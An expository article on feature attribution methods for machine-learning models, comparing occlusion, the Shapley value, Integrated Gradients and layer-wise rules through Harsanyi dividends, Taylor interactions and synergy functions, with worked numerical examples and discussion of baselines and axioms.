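# Per-variable attribution and interaction effects: do popular explanation methods share one game-theoretic mechanism?

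## Attribution scores and the model as a game

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It takes a trained model and one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and gives each input variable (each pixel, word or entry on the form) a number called an attribution score. The score is the variable's contribution to that output. A positive score usually means that the variable pushed the output up, and a negative score that it pushed the output down. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, including occlusion, the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), based on quite different principles.

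Attribution scores can show how much each feature influenced a model's decision on a particular loan applicant, an example from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, describes a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, partly to learn where the network is weak. In both cases the scores describe only the model, so a high score for income does not mean that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that such causal conclusions need assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state and which hold even less often.

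### Why methods disagree about one prediction

Two methods often give different scores for the same output of the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

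Much of the disagreement comes from what each method measures. Removal methods replace a variable with a neutral value and record how the output changes. Gradient methods use the slope of the output, which is how fast it changes when the variable moves slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show the difference with the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, resetting the variable to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removal gives a score of 1. The slope there is zero, so a gradient method gives a score of 0. They count this as a failure of plain gradients, which it is for a user who wants to know where the output came from, but zero is the right answer for a user who wants to know whether a slight change in x would matter.

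Layer-wise rules differ for another reason. They pass the score back from the output one layer at a time, dividing it at each step, so the result can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x1·x2·x3, with all three variables at 1 in the input and at 0 in the neutral case. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first and then multiplies the result by x3, a rule that splits the score evenly at each multiplication gives x3 one half, and x1 and x2 a quarter each. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 receives the half, even though both networks return the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to LRP and to DeepLIFT, another layer-wise method. How serious the objection is depends on whether the user wants to explain the function or the particular network that computes it.

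Two methods can disagree even if both ignore the model's internal structure and account for the same total change. An example is min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, compared with both at 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line between the two points. It attributes the whole change of 1 to x1, because x1 limits the output. The Shapley value averages each variable's effect over the possible orders of changing the variables from 0 to their final values, and gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

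### Baseline, masked input and game

Measuring a variable's contribution means comparing the actual case with one in which the variable is absent. Most networks cannot run with part of the input missing. An image classifier, for example, requires a number for every pixel. The user therefore chooses a baseline, which is a reference input whose values stand for "variable absent". The baseline is often an all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text.

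The choice of baseline affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x1·x2 at the point (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives each variable one half. With the baseline (1,0), it gives x1 zero and x2 the full 1, since only x2 differs between the two points. Both results are correct because they describe different comparisons. Simulations in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise show that a variable relevant under one baseline can lose its relevance under another. This dependence can be useful. In the loan example, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using the applicant's own age in the baseline, so that age scores zero and all the credit or blame goes to things the applicant could change.

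With a baseline b in place, one can switch variables on and off in any combination. Let N be the set of all variables and S any subset of it. The masked input x_S keeps the actual values of the variables in S and sets all the others to their baseline values. The game is the function v that assigns to every set S the model's output on the matching masked input:

v(S) = f(x_S).

The word "game" comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) treats the variables as players, a set S of kept variables as a coalition, and v(S) as what the coalition earns. Game theorists normally require the empty coalition to earn nothing, and subtracting the baseline output from every value ensures this. A model with n variables has 2ⁿ masked inputs, which is eight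 for three variables but far too many to list for a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels.

The running example from here on is a model of three variables,

f = 2·x1 + 6·x1²·x2 + 3·x3,

explained at the input (1,1,1) against the baseline (0,0,0). Its game has eight values.

| Variables kept | Masked input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 2 |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | 3 |
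| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | 8 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 5 |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | 3 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 11 |

Variable 2 does nothing alone and adds 6 once variable 1 is present. Variable 3 adds 3 whatever the others do.

The square on x1 is there to show that the game leaves out part of the model. Replacing x1² with x1 leaves all eight outputs unchanged, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but it lowers the slope with respect to x1 at (1,1,1) from 14 to 8. A method that uses only the table must therefore give the two models identical scores, while a gradient method can give them different ones. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) make this distinction between what they call binary features methods, such as the Shapley value, and methods that use gradients, such as Integrated Gradients.

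### Four axioms

There is no list of correct scores to check an attribution method against. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an experimental test that separated the method's faults from the model's, or from the odd effects of feeding the model altered inputs. So they turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable set of scores should have, and much of the later literature has followed them. Four axioms matter here. Below, a_i denotes the score of variable i.

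**Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

Σ a_i = v(N) − v(∅) = f(x) − f(b).

In the running example, the scores must add up to 11, the rise in the model's output. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that efficiency gives meaning to a score's size and sign, so that a score of 3 stands for 3 units of the change in output. Efficiency matters most where the output is itself a quantity, such as an insurance premium. Plausible rules can violate it. Gevaert and Saeys consider, as a naive first attempt, giving each player the average earnings of all coalitions that include that player. For the table above, this rule gives scores of 6.5, 5.5 and 5.5, which add up to 17.5 instead of 11.

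**Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

if f = α·g + β·h, then a_i(f) = α·a_i(g) + β·a_i(h).

A forest that averages its decision trees is a typical case, and a user would expect the forest's scores to be the average of the trees' scores. In the running example, linearity means we can score the terms 2·x1, 6·x1²·x2 and 3·x3 separately and add the results.

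**Null variable.** A variable that never changes the output scores zero:

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then a_i = 0.

This axiom is also called the dummy or null player axiom. Variables 2 and 3 are null in the piece 2·x1, so by completeness variable 1 receives all 2 units. For the same reason, variable 3 receives all 3 units of its own piece.

**Symmetry.** Two variables that have the same effect in every combination score the same:

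if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then a_i = a_j.

This settles the remaining piece, 6·x1²·x2. In its game, either variable alone yields 0 and the two together yield 6, so each must receive 3.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley derived in 1953, is the only rule for a game that satisfies these four axioms. The axioms can also be imposed on the model f itself, but they require less there. Symmetry then applies only if swapping the two variables leaves f unchanged at every input. Swapping x1 and x2 changes 6·x1²·x2, which is 24 at x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and 12 at x1 = 1, x2 = 2. Symmetry therefore does not apply, and a method may split the 6 units unevenly without breaking any axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms for continuous inputs, and that further axioms are needed to single one out. The 2017 paper claimed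 that Integrated Gradients was the only path method (a method that adds up slopes along a single path from baseline to input) to preserve symmetry, but later researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rebuilt the uniqueness results on different sets of axioms.

A user may also build the game by averaging the model's output over similar cases in the data instead of inserting baseline values. The axioms still hold for this game, but a variable that the model never uses can receive a nonzero score, as Sundararajan and Najmi show.

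### What "one shared mechanism" could mean

Several authors argue that the methods, despite their different designs, all distribute the model's interaction effects among the variables, each by its own rule. Interaction effects are the parts of the output that appear only when several variables are present together. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) makes this claim for fourteen methods. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as sharing a mechanism, which has three readings of different strength.

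The weakest is a *common notation*: one formula covers all the methods. Such formulas are easy to find. Sarpong and Commey observe that LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around the input), DeepLIFT, LRP, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based methods all fit the form

g(z) = a_0 + a_1·z_1 + … + a_n·z_n,

where z_i is 1 if variable i is present and 0 if it is absent, and that the methods differ in how they compute the coefficients. But any list of numbers fits this form, including numbers drawn at random. A common notation makes methods easier to compare and on its own rules out very little.

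A stronger reading, *common quantities*, is that all the methods compute their scores from the same facts about the model. This is testable, because two models that share those quantities must get the same scores from any method that uses nothing else. The eight outputs in the table cannot be the common quantities, since replacing x1² with x1 changes the gradients but not the outputs. The claim therefore needs more detail than the game contains, such as the individual terms of the function written as a sum of products of powers. Even those terms do not determine the layer-wise scores, which differ between the two ways of wiring x1·x2·x3 although the function is the same. An account that includes layer-wise rules must also use the wiring, either as one of the quantities or in the rule that divides them.

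The strongest reading is that the methods answer a *common question*, so that a user of any of them learns the same kind of fact about the model. In the running example, one user may want to know how far the output would fall if variable 1 alone went back to its baseline value. It would fall by 8, from 11 to 3. Another may want to know how fast the output rises as x1 increases slightly, and the slope is 14. A third may want variable 1's share of the total rise of 11, which requires a rule for dividing the 6 units that variables 1 and 2 produce together. All three answers can be correct at once. Sarpong and Commey propose a principle along these lines, that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their game, baseline, path and way of perturbing the input. Taken strictly, this principle leaves few disagreements to learn from,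 because methods that share all four have few remaining ways to differ.

Proving one reading of the claim does not prove the next. Occlusion, for example, removes one variable at a time from the full input. It needs no outputs beyond the eight that the Shapley value uses, so the two methods share their quantities. On the running example, its scores are 8, 6 and 3. They add up to 17 because the 6 units that variables 1 and 2 produce together disappear when either variable is removed, so occlusion counts them in both scores.

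## Interaction effects between input variables

The 6 units that occlusion counts twice in the running example are an interaction effect, which is easy to see in the model's formula. A trained network has no such readable formula, so its interaction effects must be computed from its outputs. John Harsanyi gave a rule for doing this in a 1963 paper on bargaining among many players.

### The Harsanyi dividend

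The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is the part of the output that appears only when all variables of S are present. With |S| for the number of variables in S, the formula is

H(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T).

The output with all of S kept has a plus sign, the outputs with one variable fewer have a minus sign, those with two fewer have a plus sign again, and so on. Mathematicians call the same operation the Möbius transform. For a single variable it gives the independent effect, v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair it gives

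H({i,j}) = v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅),

where the last term puts back a baseline output that the two before it removed twice. The eight outputs of the running example yield these dividends:

| Set | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| {2} | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| {1,2} | 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 | 6 |
| {1,3} | 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 3 − 0 − 3 + 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 − 8 − 5 − 3 + 2 + 0 + 3 − 0 | 0 |

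The three nonzero dividends match the model's three terms, although the calculation used only the model's outputs. The empty set also has a dividend, the baseline output, which is 0 here.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, list a property that makes the alternating signs easier to understand. The dividend of a pair is the effect of one variable when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent. For variables 1 and 2 in the running example, that is 6 − 0 = 6. The same subtraction extends to larger sets, one variable at a time. If a pair's dividend is zero, as with variables 1 and 3, neither variable changes the other's effect.

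Ren and colleagues interpret each dividend as an AND relation. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any of the three removes that meaning's contribution to the output of a deep neural network. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use "green hand", meaning a beginner, as a similar example.

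### Rebuilding the output, and why only these numbers do it

Adding up the dividends of all subsets of S, the empty set included, returns the output with S kept:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} H(T).

Keeping variables 1 and 2 gives 2 + 0 + 6 = 8, keeping 1 and 3 gives 2 + 3 = 5, and keeping all the variables gives 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, as in the table of outputs. The sums always match the outputs because replacing every H(T) with its definition cancels every term except v(S). If L is S with k variables removed, v(L) appears once with a plus sign, k times with a minus sign, k(k−1)/2 times with a plus sign, and so on. These signed counts add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless k is zero.

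No other list of numbers, with one for each set of variables, adds up to the right output on every masked input. In any list that does, the number for the empty set must equal v(∅), because it is the only one that counts when every variable is at its baseline value. Keeping only variable 1 adds one new number, which must be v({1}) − v(∅). Once the numbers for all of a larger set's smaller subsets are known, the equation for that set has only one unknown, which is the set's own number. Ren and colleagues prove uniqueness by this induction. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) makes the equivalent point that (−1)^(|S|−|T|) is the only coefficient that matches the output on all masked inputs.

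The dividends and the outputs therefore contain the same information in two forms. Any score that is a weighted sum of masked outputs is also a weighted sum of dividends, whatever its original motivation. Rewriting such a method in terms of interactions takes only algebra, and the interesting question is which weights result.

Reproducing a network's outputs exactly from the dividends does not show that the network uses the corresponding combinations of variables. Eight random numbers also have eight dividends that reproduce them exactly. Li and Zhang raise the concern about their own group's earlier work that the dividends might be only a mathematical transformation of the output. They look for evidence that the algebra does not guarantee, such as whether the same combinations recur across inputs and across separately trained networks.

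### A second route through Taylor terms

The dividends come from the game, so they too miss the square on x1. An account that covers gradient methods needs smaller pieces. Deng and colleagues take these pieces from the model's Taylor expansion at the baseline, which writes the output as a sum of products of powers:

f(x) = f(b) + Σ_κ c_κ · (x1 − b1)^κ1 · … · (xn − bn)^κn.

Each κ lists the degree of each variable. The coefficient c_κ is the matching partial derivative of f at the baseline, divided by κ1!·…·κn!. Each product multiplied by its coefficient is a Taylor term. The running example is a polynomial around (0,0,0), so its Taylor terms are 2·x1, 6·x1²·x2 and 3·x3, with degrees (1,0,0), (2,1,0) and (0,0,1).

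A Taylor term behaves like an AND relation among the variables that have a positive degree in it. Deng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition network with a term that multiplies the squared distance of the eye variable from its baseline by the distances of the nose and mouth variables from theirs. If any of the three variables is set to its baseline value, the whole term becomes zero.

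Their Theorem 1 states that the Taylor terms involving exactly the variables of S add up to H(S). The proof takes the expansion and evaluates it at a masked input x_T. Every variable outside T is at its baseline value, so every term that contains such a variable vanishes. The variables inside T have the same values as in the full input, so every remaining term has the same value as it has there. The output on x_T is therefore the baseline output plus all terms whose variables lie within T. Now sort these terms by the exact set of variables they contain, and write J(S) for the sum of the terms that contain exactly S. Then

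f(x_T) = f(b) + Σ_{S⊆T, S≠∅} J(S) for every T.

This is the rebuilding equation again, with J in place of H. Since only one set of numbers can satisfy it, J(S) = H(S).

The function (x1 + x2)³ illustrates the theorem when several terms contain the same set of variables. At (1,2), with a baseline of (0,0), the output is 27, while x1 alone gives 1 and x2 alone gives 8. The dividend of the pair is 27 − 1 − 8 = 18. Expanding the cube produces two terms with both variables, 3·x1²·x2 = 6 and 3·x1·x2² = 12, which also add up to 18. The dividend is only the sum of such terms, so it can be zero when the individual terms are not. For example, x1²·x2 − x1·x2 has a pair dividend of 0 at (1,1) because its two terms cancel.

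### Synergy functions for continuous inputs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, keep more of the model in a different way. They use the same alternating sum as Harsanyi but let the input x vary, so that each set of variables receives a function instead of a number:

φ_S(x) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(x_T).

They call φ_S the synergy function of S. In the running example, φ for {1,2} is 6·x1²·x2, and its value at (1,1,1) is the dividend 6. One of their own examples is a + b·x1² + c·sin x2 + d·x1·x2² with the baseline (0,0). The constant a belongs to the empty set, b·x1² to the first variable, c·sin x2 to the second, and d·x1·x2² to the pair.

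Each synergy function is either zero or what they call a pure interaction. A pure interaction of S depends on all the variables in S and on no others, and it is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function splits into pure interactions in exactly one way. They also show that the synergy function is the only rule for assigning interactions to all sets of variables that satisfies four axioms:

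- **Completeness.** The interactions of all nonempty sets add up to f(x) − f(b).
- **Null feature.** If f does not vary with some variable, every set that contains the variable has zero interaction.
- **Linearity of zero-valued functions.** If a set has zero interaction in a function g, adding g to f does not change that set's interaction in f.
- **Baseline test.** If f stays constant while all variables outside S are at their baseline values, S has zero interaction.

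To prove this, they compare f with the function f_S(x) = f(x_S), which depends only on the variables in S. The two functions agree whenever the variables outside S are at their baseline values, so by the baseline test S has zero interaction in f − f_S. By linearity, S then has the same interaction in f as in f_S. By the null-feature axiom, only S and its subsets can have nonzero interactions in f_S, and by completeness these sum to f(x_S) − f(b). Working up from single variables to larger sets, they have one unknown to solve for at each step.

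The baseline test is the most questionable of the axioms, since linearity is weaker here than in its usual form and completeness is unlikely to draw objections. For example, for x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1) with the baseline (0,0,0), the pair {1,2} has zero interaction because the product stays at zero while variable 3 is absent. But variable 3 is present in the actual input, where variables 1 and 2 each affect the product only if the other is present. A user who wants to know how two variables interact in the context of the real input needs a different quantity, which adds the dividends of larger sets containing the pair.

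### Where the Taylor expansion fails

Dividends and synergy functions can be defined without derivatives, but Theorem 1 requires derivatives and also requires the Taylor series to converge to the right output at every masked input. Common networks violate both conditions.

Networks built with ReLU have kinks, so they have no Taylor expansion that holds across the input space, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For example, the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is flat at zero around the baseline (0,0), so all its derivatives and Taylor terms there are zero. Its output is 1 at (1,1) but 0 when only one variable is 1, so the pair has a dividend of 1, which the Taylor terms do not capture.

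Deng and colleagues propose studying ReLU networks by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that resembles it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest the same and note that a parameter can bring softplus as close to ReLU as one likes. However, the closer softplus is to ReLU, the smaller the region around the kink at 0 where its Taylor series converges. With sharpness β, softplus is ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, and its series around 0 converges only for x within π/β of 0, which is about 0.31 when β = 10.

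Smoothness alone is no guarantee either. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has derivatives of every order at every real number, but its power series around 0 converges only within a distance of π. This is because the denominator is zero at the complex number x = iπ, and a power series cannot converge farther out than the nearest such point. At x = 4 the sigmoid is 0.98. Stopping the series at the powers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives 1.50, 0.17, 2.30, −1.15 and 4.44, and adding more terms increases the error.

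With several variables, the Taylor series can converge for each variable alone but diverge for their interaction. This happens for the sigmoid of x1 + x2 at (2,2), with (0,0) as the baseline. Changing one variable brings the sum to 2, which is within the convergence limit, so that variable's Taylor terms add up to its independent effect of 0.38. Changing both brings the sum to 4, which exceeds the limit. The pair's dividend is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50, or about −0.28, but the corresponding Taylor terms diverge. A neuron that sums hundreds of pixels can easily exceed the same limit.

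The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the infinite series is exact at every masked input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn go further and state that every analytic function on a box of inputs has a series around the baseline that converges on the whole box. They count sigmoid networks among the analytic models, but the sigmoid is a counterexample if the box extends more than π from the baseline. An analytic function has a convergent series near each point, but that series may not converge on the whole box. Their results that rely on the expansion hold for polynomials and for other functions whose series does converge there.

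Deng and colleagues checked their Taylor formulas numerically, but under easy conditions. They trained second-order polynomials and small sigmoid networks on images of handwritten digits, and used only the terms of total degree one and two. For the seven methods they tried on the sigmoid networks, the formulas differed from the actual scores by less than 3% on average. However, they made each baseline by adding random noise to the input. A short Taylor series is accurate over small distances, so the test provides little evidence about an all-black baseline far from the image.

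Without Taylor terms, the dividends still exist, are unique and reconstruct every masked output. The synergy functions also remain defined and unique, since Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's uniqueness proof does not use derivatives. For example, min(x1, x2) has a kink at the baseline (0,0), but its dividends at (1,3) are 0 for each variable and 1 for the pair. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagreed on this example because they divided that single interaction effect differently. However, a dividend can no longer be split into terms with degrees, so any degree-based account of a method needs other support.

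### Interaction and correlation

Whether two variables interact depends on the model, not on whether they are correlated in the data. Height and weight may be almost perfectly correlated in a set of medical records, but a model that computes x1 + x2 from them has no interaction effect, because each variable adds the same amount whatever the value of the other. Two fair coins tossed separately are uncorrelated, but a model that outputs 1 when both land heads and 0 otherwise has only an interaction effect.

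Ren and colleagues point out that the dividends match the output on all masked inputs whether or not the input variables depend on one another. The calculation uses the model's outputs on fixed combinations of values, regardless of how often those combinations occur, so some masked inputs may resemble no real case, such as one that pairs a tall person's height with an infant's weight. Correlation between inputs doesn't affect the dividends when the baseline is fixed, but it can produce dividends when the user fills in absent variables by sampling from the data.

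### How the baseline shapes the interactions

The choice of baseline changes how a model's output on a given input is divided into independent and interaction effects, but not the output itself. For x1·x2 at (3,2) with a baseline of (0,0), changing either variable alone leaves the output at 0, so the whole output of 6 is an interaction effect. With a baseline of (1,1), the baseline output is already 1, raising x1 to 3 adds 2, and raising x2 to 2 adds 1. The remaining 2 is the pair's interaction effect, or dividend.

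Changing the baseline can also change the kind of relation the dividends describe. For example, suppose the model computes "x1 or x2", which is 1 if at least one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Input and baseline | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | H({1}) | H({2}) | H({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) against (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,0) against (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

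In the first row, either variable is enough on its own, so the two independent effects count the same unit of output twice, and the interaction effect of −1 corrects the overlap. A negative interaction effect of this kind is a sign of redundancy. In the second row, a variable is "present" when its value is 0. The output falls only when both variables are 0, so the interaction effect of −1 is the whole change and requires both variables to be present, as in an AND relation.

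Swapping input and baseline works for any number of variables. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) explains that keeping only the variables in S before the swap gives the same masked input as keeping only the other variables after it. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) uses this to define the OR effect of a set of variables as minus the set's dividend after the swap. For "x1 or x2" at (1,1), the OR effect of the pair is 1 and that of each single variable is 0. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) repeats the construction for language models.

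A model no longer has a unique description once OR effects are allowed. For example, "x1 or x2" can be described by three dividends (1, 1 and −1) or by a single OR effect of 1, and both descriptions match all four outputs exactly. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) splits the output into one part for AND effects and another for OR effects, choosing the split with a penalty that favours few, small effects. The uniqueness proof still holds within each part, but the split depends on a preference for short explanations.

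The choice of baseline is similarly free, because the dividends reproduce the masked outputs exactly under every baseline. Ren and colleagues call the best choice an open problem. They start from each variable's average value and adjust it within a small range to get fewer large effects. Li and Zhang use averages for tabular data and for photographs of faces and birds, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that some models may have no input that represents the absence of the variables, and that explanations of this type may not suit those models.

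## Methods that remove variables: occlusion and the Shapley value

The most direct way to score a variable is to remove it and see how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early test of this kind, in which researchers covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. They wanted to know whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings.

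Occlusion methods and the Shapley value both use the model's outputs on masked inputs, so they differ only in their allocation weights, which are the shares of each dividend that a variable receives.

### Occlusion

Occlusion-1 removes one variable from the full input and leaves all the others in place:

a_i = v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

The first output, v(N), is the sum of all dividends. The second is the sum of the dividends of all sets that do not contain i. Subtracting leaves

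a_i = Σ_{S∋i} H(S).

Deng and colleagues prove this through Taylor terms, but the subtraction needs no derivatives, so the result also holds for ReLU networks.

Occlusion-1 thus credits every member of a set with the whole of the set's effect. This is why its scores of 8, 6 and 3 in the running example add up to 17 instead of 11. In general, the method counts each dividend |S| times, so the scores exceed the change in output by

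Σ_S (|S| − 1)·H(S).

When variables interact, Occlusion-1's attributions can add up to more than the network's output, and the excess grows with the size of the interaction. Deng and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises a study room by computing 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture. With all three objects present, the output is 5. Occlusion-1 gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2. These add up to 9, an excess of 4, because the method counts the three-way effect of 2 three times.

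When the interaction effect is negative, the same formula gives scores that sum to less than the change in output. For "x1 or x2" at (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), the dividends are 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for their interaction. The output rises from 0 to 1, but Occlusion-1 gives both variables a score of zero, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. A user who treats low-scoring variables as unimportant would discard both.

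For images, it is common to remove a whole patch at a time. Occlusion-patch gives every pixel i in a patch P the same score:

a_i = v(N) − v(N∖P) = Σ_{S∩P≠∅} H(S).

A pixel's score now includes every effect that involves any pixel in its patch, even effects that don't involve the pixel itself. Suppose variables 2 and 3 of the running example form a patch. Masking both lowers the output from 11 to 2, so each scores 9. Variable 3's score includes the 6 units that variables 1 and 2 produce together, and variable 2's score includes the 3 units that variable 3 produces alone.

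Deng and colleagues treat this as a mistaken allocation, and it is one if the user reads the scores as describing single pixels. If the user treats each patch as one variable, Occlusion-patch is Occlusion-1 on a game with fewer players. Grouping can also remove the overcount. For example, if variables 1 and 2 form one patch and variable 3 forms another, no interaction crosses the patch border, so the patch scores of 8 and 3 add up to the correct total of 11.

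Prediction Difference also extends Occlusion-1, by drawing many replacement values for the removed variable from a probability distribution and averaging the resulting scores. The distribution can depend on the other variables, so that the replacements are consistent with them. For x1·x2 at (3,2), with 0 and 1 as equally likely replacements, setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 6 and setting it to 1 lowers it by 4, so x1 scores 5. For x2, the drops are 6 and 3, so it scores 4.5. The scores still overcount, since they add up to 9.5 while the output exceeds its average over the baselines (0,0) and (1,1) by only 5.5.

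To express these scores in terms of dividends, Deng and colleagues assume that all variables share one sampled baseline value. The scores do not depend on this assumption, but their division into independent and interaction effects does. For example, when 1 replaces x1, the drop of 4 is half independent effect and half interaction effect if the baseline of x2 is also 1, but entirely interaction effect if the baseline of x2 is 0.

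### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a variable's effect over all the orders in which the variables can arrive, that is, switch from their baseline values to their actual ones:

a_i = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the variables of S arrive before i. In the running example, variable 1 adds 2 in the three orders where it arrives before variable 2 and 8 in the other three, so its score is the average, 5. Variable 2 adds 0 when it arrives before variable 1 and 6 when it arrives after, so its score is 3. Variable 3 always adds 3. The scores (5, 3, 3) add up to 11.

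The four axioms lead to a much shorter formula. Consider a game whose only nonzero dividend is h, which belongs to a set S of variables. The output is h if all the variables in S are present and 0 otherwise. A variable outside S never changes the output, so its score is zero by the null-variable axiom. If a combination contains neither of two members of S, adding either one leaves the output at 0 because the other is still missing. By symmetry, all members of S therefore have the same score. By completeness, the scores add up to h, so each member receives h/|S|.

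Every game is a sum of such one-dividend games plus a constant, as the rebuilding equation shows. The constant adds nothing to any score, since no variable affects it. Linearity lets us add up the scores of the separate games, which gives

a_i = Σ_{S∋i} H(S)/|S|.

Averaging over orders gives the same result. In any order, the effect of S appears when its last member is added, and each member is equally likely to be last.

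Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Harsanyi with noticing this equal division. They also cite a theorem that the Shapley value is the only linear method that divides every pure interaction equally among its members. If one accepts linearity, then, whether to choose the Shapley value depends on whether equal division is right.

### What counts as a variable's own contribution

A variable's effect depends on which others are already present, so each method must specify when to measure it. Occlusion-1 measures the effect when all the others are present, as if the variable were always added last. Measuring it when the variable is added first gives only the independent effect. The Shapley value averages the effect over all orders in which the variables can be added.

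| Convention | Share of H(S) per member, for sets of two or more | Scores in the running example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable arrives first | 0 | (2, 0, 3) | 5 |
| Variable arrives last (Occlusion-1) | 1 | (8, 6, 3) | 17 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 1/\|S\| | (5, 3, 3) | 11 |

Occlusion-1 gives the exact change in output when the user resets one variable, which the Shapley value generally does not. If resetting variable 1 lowers the output by 8 when variable 2 is present and by 2 when it is absent, the Shapley value of variable 1 is the average, 5, which matches neither change. However, the Shapley scores account for the whole output without counting anything twice. Computing them exactly for n variables requires all 2ⁿ outputs, while Occlusion-1 needs only n + 1.

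Human explanations often follow the occlusion convention. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a beetle that grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, when the beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If the output is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, occlusion-1 gives the temperature 1 and each mutation 0, which matches Lipton's answer. The Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. This ranks the causes in the same order, but Kumar and colleagues object to dividing the credit among all three.

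### Disputes over the axioms

Linearity has drawn the most criticism. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has little meaning of its own, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the null-variable axiom). A sum is meaningful when the model is itself a sum, as in a forest of decision trees. But the proof above applies linearity to one-dividend games, which are not separately trained models, so the forest example justifies only part of what the proof needs.

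Kumar and colleagues illustrate the need for the axiom with a rule that gives null variables zero and divides the output equally among the others. This rule satisfies symmetry, completeness and the null-variable axiom, but it is useless for a linear model because it gives a variable with a large coefficient the same score as one with a tiny coefficient. The Shapley value gives each variable in a linear model its coefficient times its difference from its average, provided that the variables are independent and the game averages over absent ones. Kumar and colleagues concede that some form of linearity seems necessary for such models.

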